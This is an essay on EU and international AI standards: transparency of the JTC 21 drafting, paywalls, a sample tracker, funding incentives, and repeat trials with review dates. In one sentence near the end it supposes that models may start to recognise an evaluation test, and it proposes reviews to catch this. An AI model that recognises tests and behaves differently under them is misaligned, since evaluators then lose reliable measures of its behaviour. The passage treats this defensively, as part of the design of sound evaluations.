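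### Drafts that outsiders can't read

Before a standard is published, outsiders can often see what stage the draft has reached but not its text. On 27 November 2026 the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, asked the Commission to make the development of EU standards for AI more transparent. Her request concerns what the Commission should obtain from the bodies that write the standards (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). She can't force the Commission to comply.

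The case began when Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group that monitors lobbying, complained that JTC 21 published neither minutes nor a list of participants, and that its members were under strict confidentiality rules. The European Commission replied in *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) that transparency was a key principle for standards bodies and part of a code of conduct that all participants must respect. In May 2025 the campaign group asked the Commission for the experts' affiliations and for the agendas and minutes of the working group responsible for risk management. The Commission later replied that it didn't hold them.

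The group complained to the Ombudsman in July 2025, and she opened an inquiry in September. The group wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, the minutes and the working documents, and to make consultants name their clients. It also wanted a better balance of interests, because it believed a few large companies dominated the work.

The European Commission gave its full reply in February 2026. It accepts that it must monitor the work closely, and seven of its officials follow JTC 21 as observers. But it regards the drafting as a private activity, and argues that a standard becomes part of EU law only when it is cited in the Official Journal. It therefore believes that the court ruling that gave the public access to certain harmonised standards doesn't extend to drafts or minutes. It also says that releasing them would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC, the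 bodies that run JTC 21. Anyone can still comment on a draft during the public enquiry.

The legal point is unsettled. The European Ombudsman's letter of 30 April 2026, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, notes that the court took no position on agendas, minutes and lists of participants.

The public enquiry comes rather late for tracking the work. By then the experts have usually made the main choices, and a newcomer can't see which alternatives they rejected or why.

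The Commission also cites a survey in which more than half of JTC 21's experts were independent or came from civil society groups, public authorities or academia. This is some evidence against the claim that big companies dominate. But an "independent" expert may be a consultant paid by a developer, which is why the group wanted consultants to name their clients. The public can't easily check the survey, because the results are on a platform that requires a login.

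Keeping some discussions private makes sense, because an engineer may speak more freely about a weakness in her employer's product if nobody will quote her. A committee could protect her and still publish each expert's employer, a list of the open disagreements, and the reasons for each major change. CEN and CENELEC already report to the Commission every six months on the AI standards, so a public version of those reports would take little extra work.

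### Standards that outsiders have to buy

Outsiders can't always check what a standard requires, even after it is published. They can count the binding provisions in EN 304 223 because ETSI lets anyone download it. For a standard behind a paywall, the free summary rarely shows whether a provision is binding ("shall") or recommended ("should"). Buying 50 standards to compare, at the price of ISO/IEC 27090, would cost a researcher more than 10,000 Swiss francs.

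On 6 October 2026 the Commission proposed a new law on standardisation that would make some standards free. It would apply to the roughly 3,650 harmonised standards among about 27,000 European standards, according to *UE vrea să taie 300 milioane de euro pe an*, an article on the Romanian news site Gândul. The rest could remain on sale. The European Parliament and the Council still have to consider the proposal.

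The proposal also aims to cut the average time for developing a standard from around six years to four, according to The Legal 500's *Commercially Connected Shorts* (2026), and that target is easy to track. Committees could reach it by resolving disputes sooner or by leaving out the disputed requirements. The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026) adds that companies could use interim outputs to support claims of conformity. If so, anyone tracking use would have to record which version each company had used.

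### A sample tracker

A government could collect the public information in one table. The rows below show a real document from each domain and its latest confirmed stage.

| Domain | Need | Document and body | Confirmed stage | Next date | Known omission | Evidence of use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Show which attackers a developer can withstand | EN 304 223, ETSI | Published December 2025 | None confirmed; national adoption was due by 30 September 2026 | No graded security levels | Estonia's standards body lists it |
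| Evaluation | Let two laboratories get the same score for a model that writes text | ISO/IEC 42119-8, SC 42 | Working draft, June 2026 | None confirmed | Covers text prompts and text answers, not agents that use tools | None, as it is unpublished |
| Monitoring | Record faults so that someone can spot a pattern | ISO/IEC 24970, SC 42 | Final draft, June 2026 | Publication, but no date confirmed | No threshold for taking action | The European draft prEN 18229-1 relies on it |

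The last column is the weakest. A catalogue entry and a reference in another draft show that standards bodies have noticed these documents, but not that any developer follows them. A full tracker should also have a column for evidence of effect. All three entries would be blank today, but officials are more likely to pay for this evidence if they can see that it is missing.

Each row also needs the date of the last check, because registers can give conflicting information, as they do about ISO/IEC 24970. If checking a row took an hour every three months, 100 rows would take 400 hours a year, or about a quarter of one person's working time. Several governments could easily share that work.

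### How payments can reward weak standards

Suppose a funder pays $1 million for each published standard. One team writes three short guides of recommendations for evaluators, on planning, running and reporting a test, and collects $3 million. Another team puts the same effort into a single test method, finds in a trial that laboratories can't reproduce each other's results, and rewrites the method. The second team publishes a year late and collects $1 million, so it will probably write guides next time.

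Paying teams when a standard is published also affects the vote. A team that needs a two-thirds majority to get paid can win over reluctant countries by changing "shall" to "should", which turns a requirement into a recommendation. The register will record a success with either wording.

Counting participation has a similar weakness. The European Commission gives an average of about €4.2 million a year to four organisations that represent small firms, consumers, workers and environmental interests in all kinds of standards work. It reports that their participation in technical discussions has grown. This shows that the money paid for attendance, but not whether it changed any requirement. Paying for each comment would be worse, since a committee can already receive hundreds on one draft. A funder could instead ask each organisation which three changes it most wanted and what the committee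 did about them.

For the $3 million test method in the earlier example, a funder could divide the grant like this:

| Share | Amount | When the funder pays |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | $1.8 million | In stages, as the team does the work |
| 15% | $450,000 | When the laboratories publish the data from their first trial |
| 15% | $450,000 | When they publish the data from the second trial, along with the revised draft |
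| 10% | $300,000 | Two years after publication, when an independent group has reported on the method's use and effect |

The trial payments should not depend on good results, because that would give the team a reason to choose easy cases and friendly laboratories. The funder can still end the project if the first trial goes badly, and the team will want it to continue, so someone else should choose the laboratories and the models.

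The final 10% should likewise be paid only once the independent report appears, whatever it concludes. Holding back that money gives the team a reason to keep records and answer questions after publication, when it might otherwise move on.

### Repeat trials and review dates

A trial between laboratories would give the tracker a measure of repeatability. In the trial budgeted earlier, with 1,500 fictional records and a 2% omission rate, chance alone would produce a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of about 0.36 percentage points between the laboratories' results. This is the square root of 0.02 × 0.98 ÷ 1,500. The tracker could show the actual spread next to that figure. At least one laboratory should have had no part in writing the method, so that it relies only on the written instructions.

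Laboratories can also agree on a wrong answer, so the method needs checking against something else. The European Commission's *EU moves to more ethical sunscreen testing* (September 2026) reported on a comparison of two ways to measure how well sunscreen protects skin, which found that a laboratory method was reliable and more ethical than testing on human volunteers. Pharmacists could likewise check a sample of real discharge letters by hand and compare the error rate with the result on the fictional records. This would be too expensive to do for every model, but an annual check would show whether the cheaper test was still a good guide.

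In the other two domains, a government could measure a standard's effect by staging failures. For cybersecurity, approved experts could try to copy a developer's weights before and after it adopted the standard. For monitoring, the hospital could put 20 faulty letters about fictional patients into a practice system and record how many its staff reported, and how fast. A certificate would not show that a company with excellent logs had found only two of the 20.

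Evaluation standards also need fixed review dates, because models are changing too fast to wait five years for a review. A committee could check the tasks every year and the whole method every two years. It could hold an extra review if most new models scored above 95%, or if researchers found that models had started to recognise the test.

Each annual check should include one old, unchanged model. An open-weight model would suit this because the laboratories can keep their own copy, which the developer can't update. If the model's score moves by more than chance would explain, the cause must be the test or the laboratory. If a committee misses a review, the register should mark the standard as overdue, and public buyers could refuse new certificates based on it until somebody has rerun the test.
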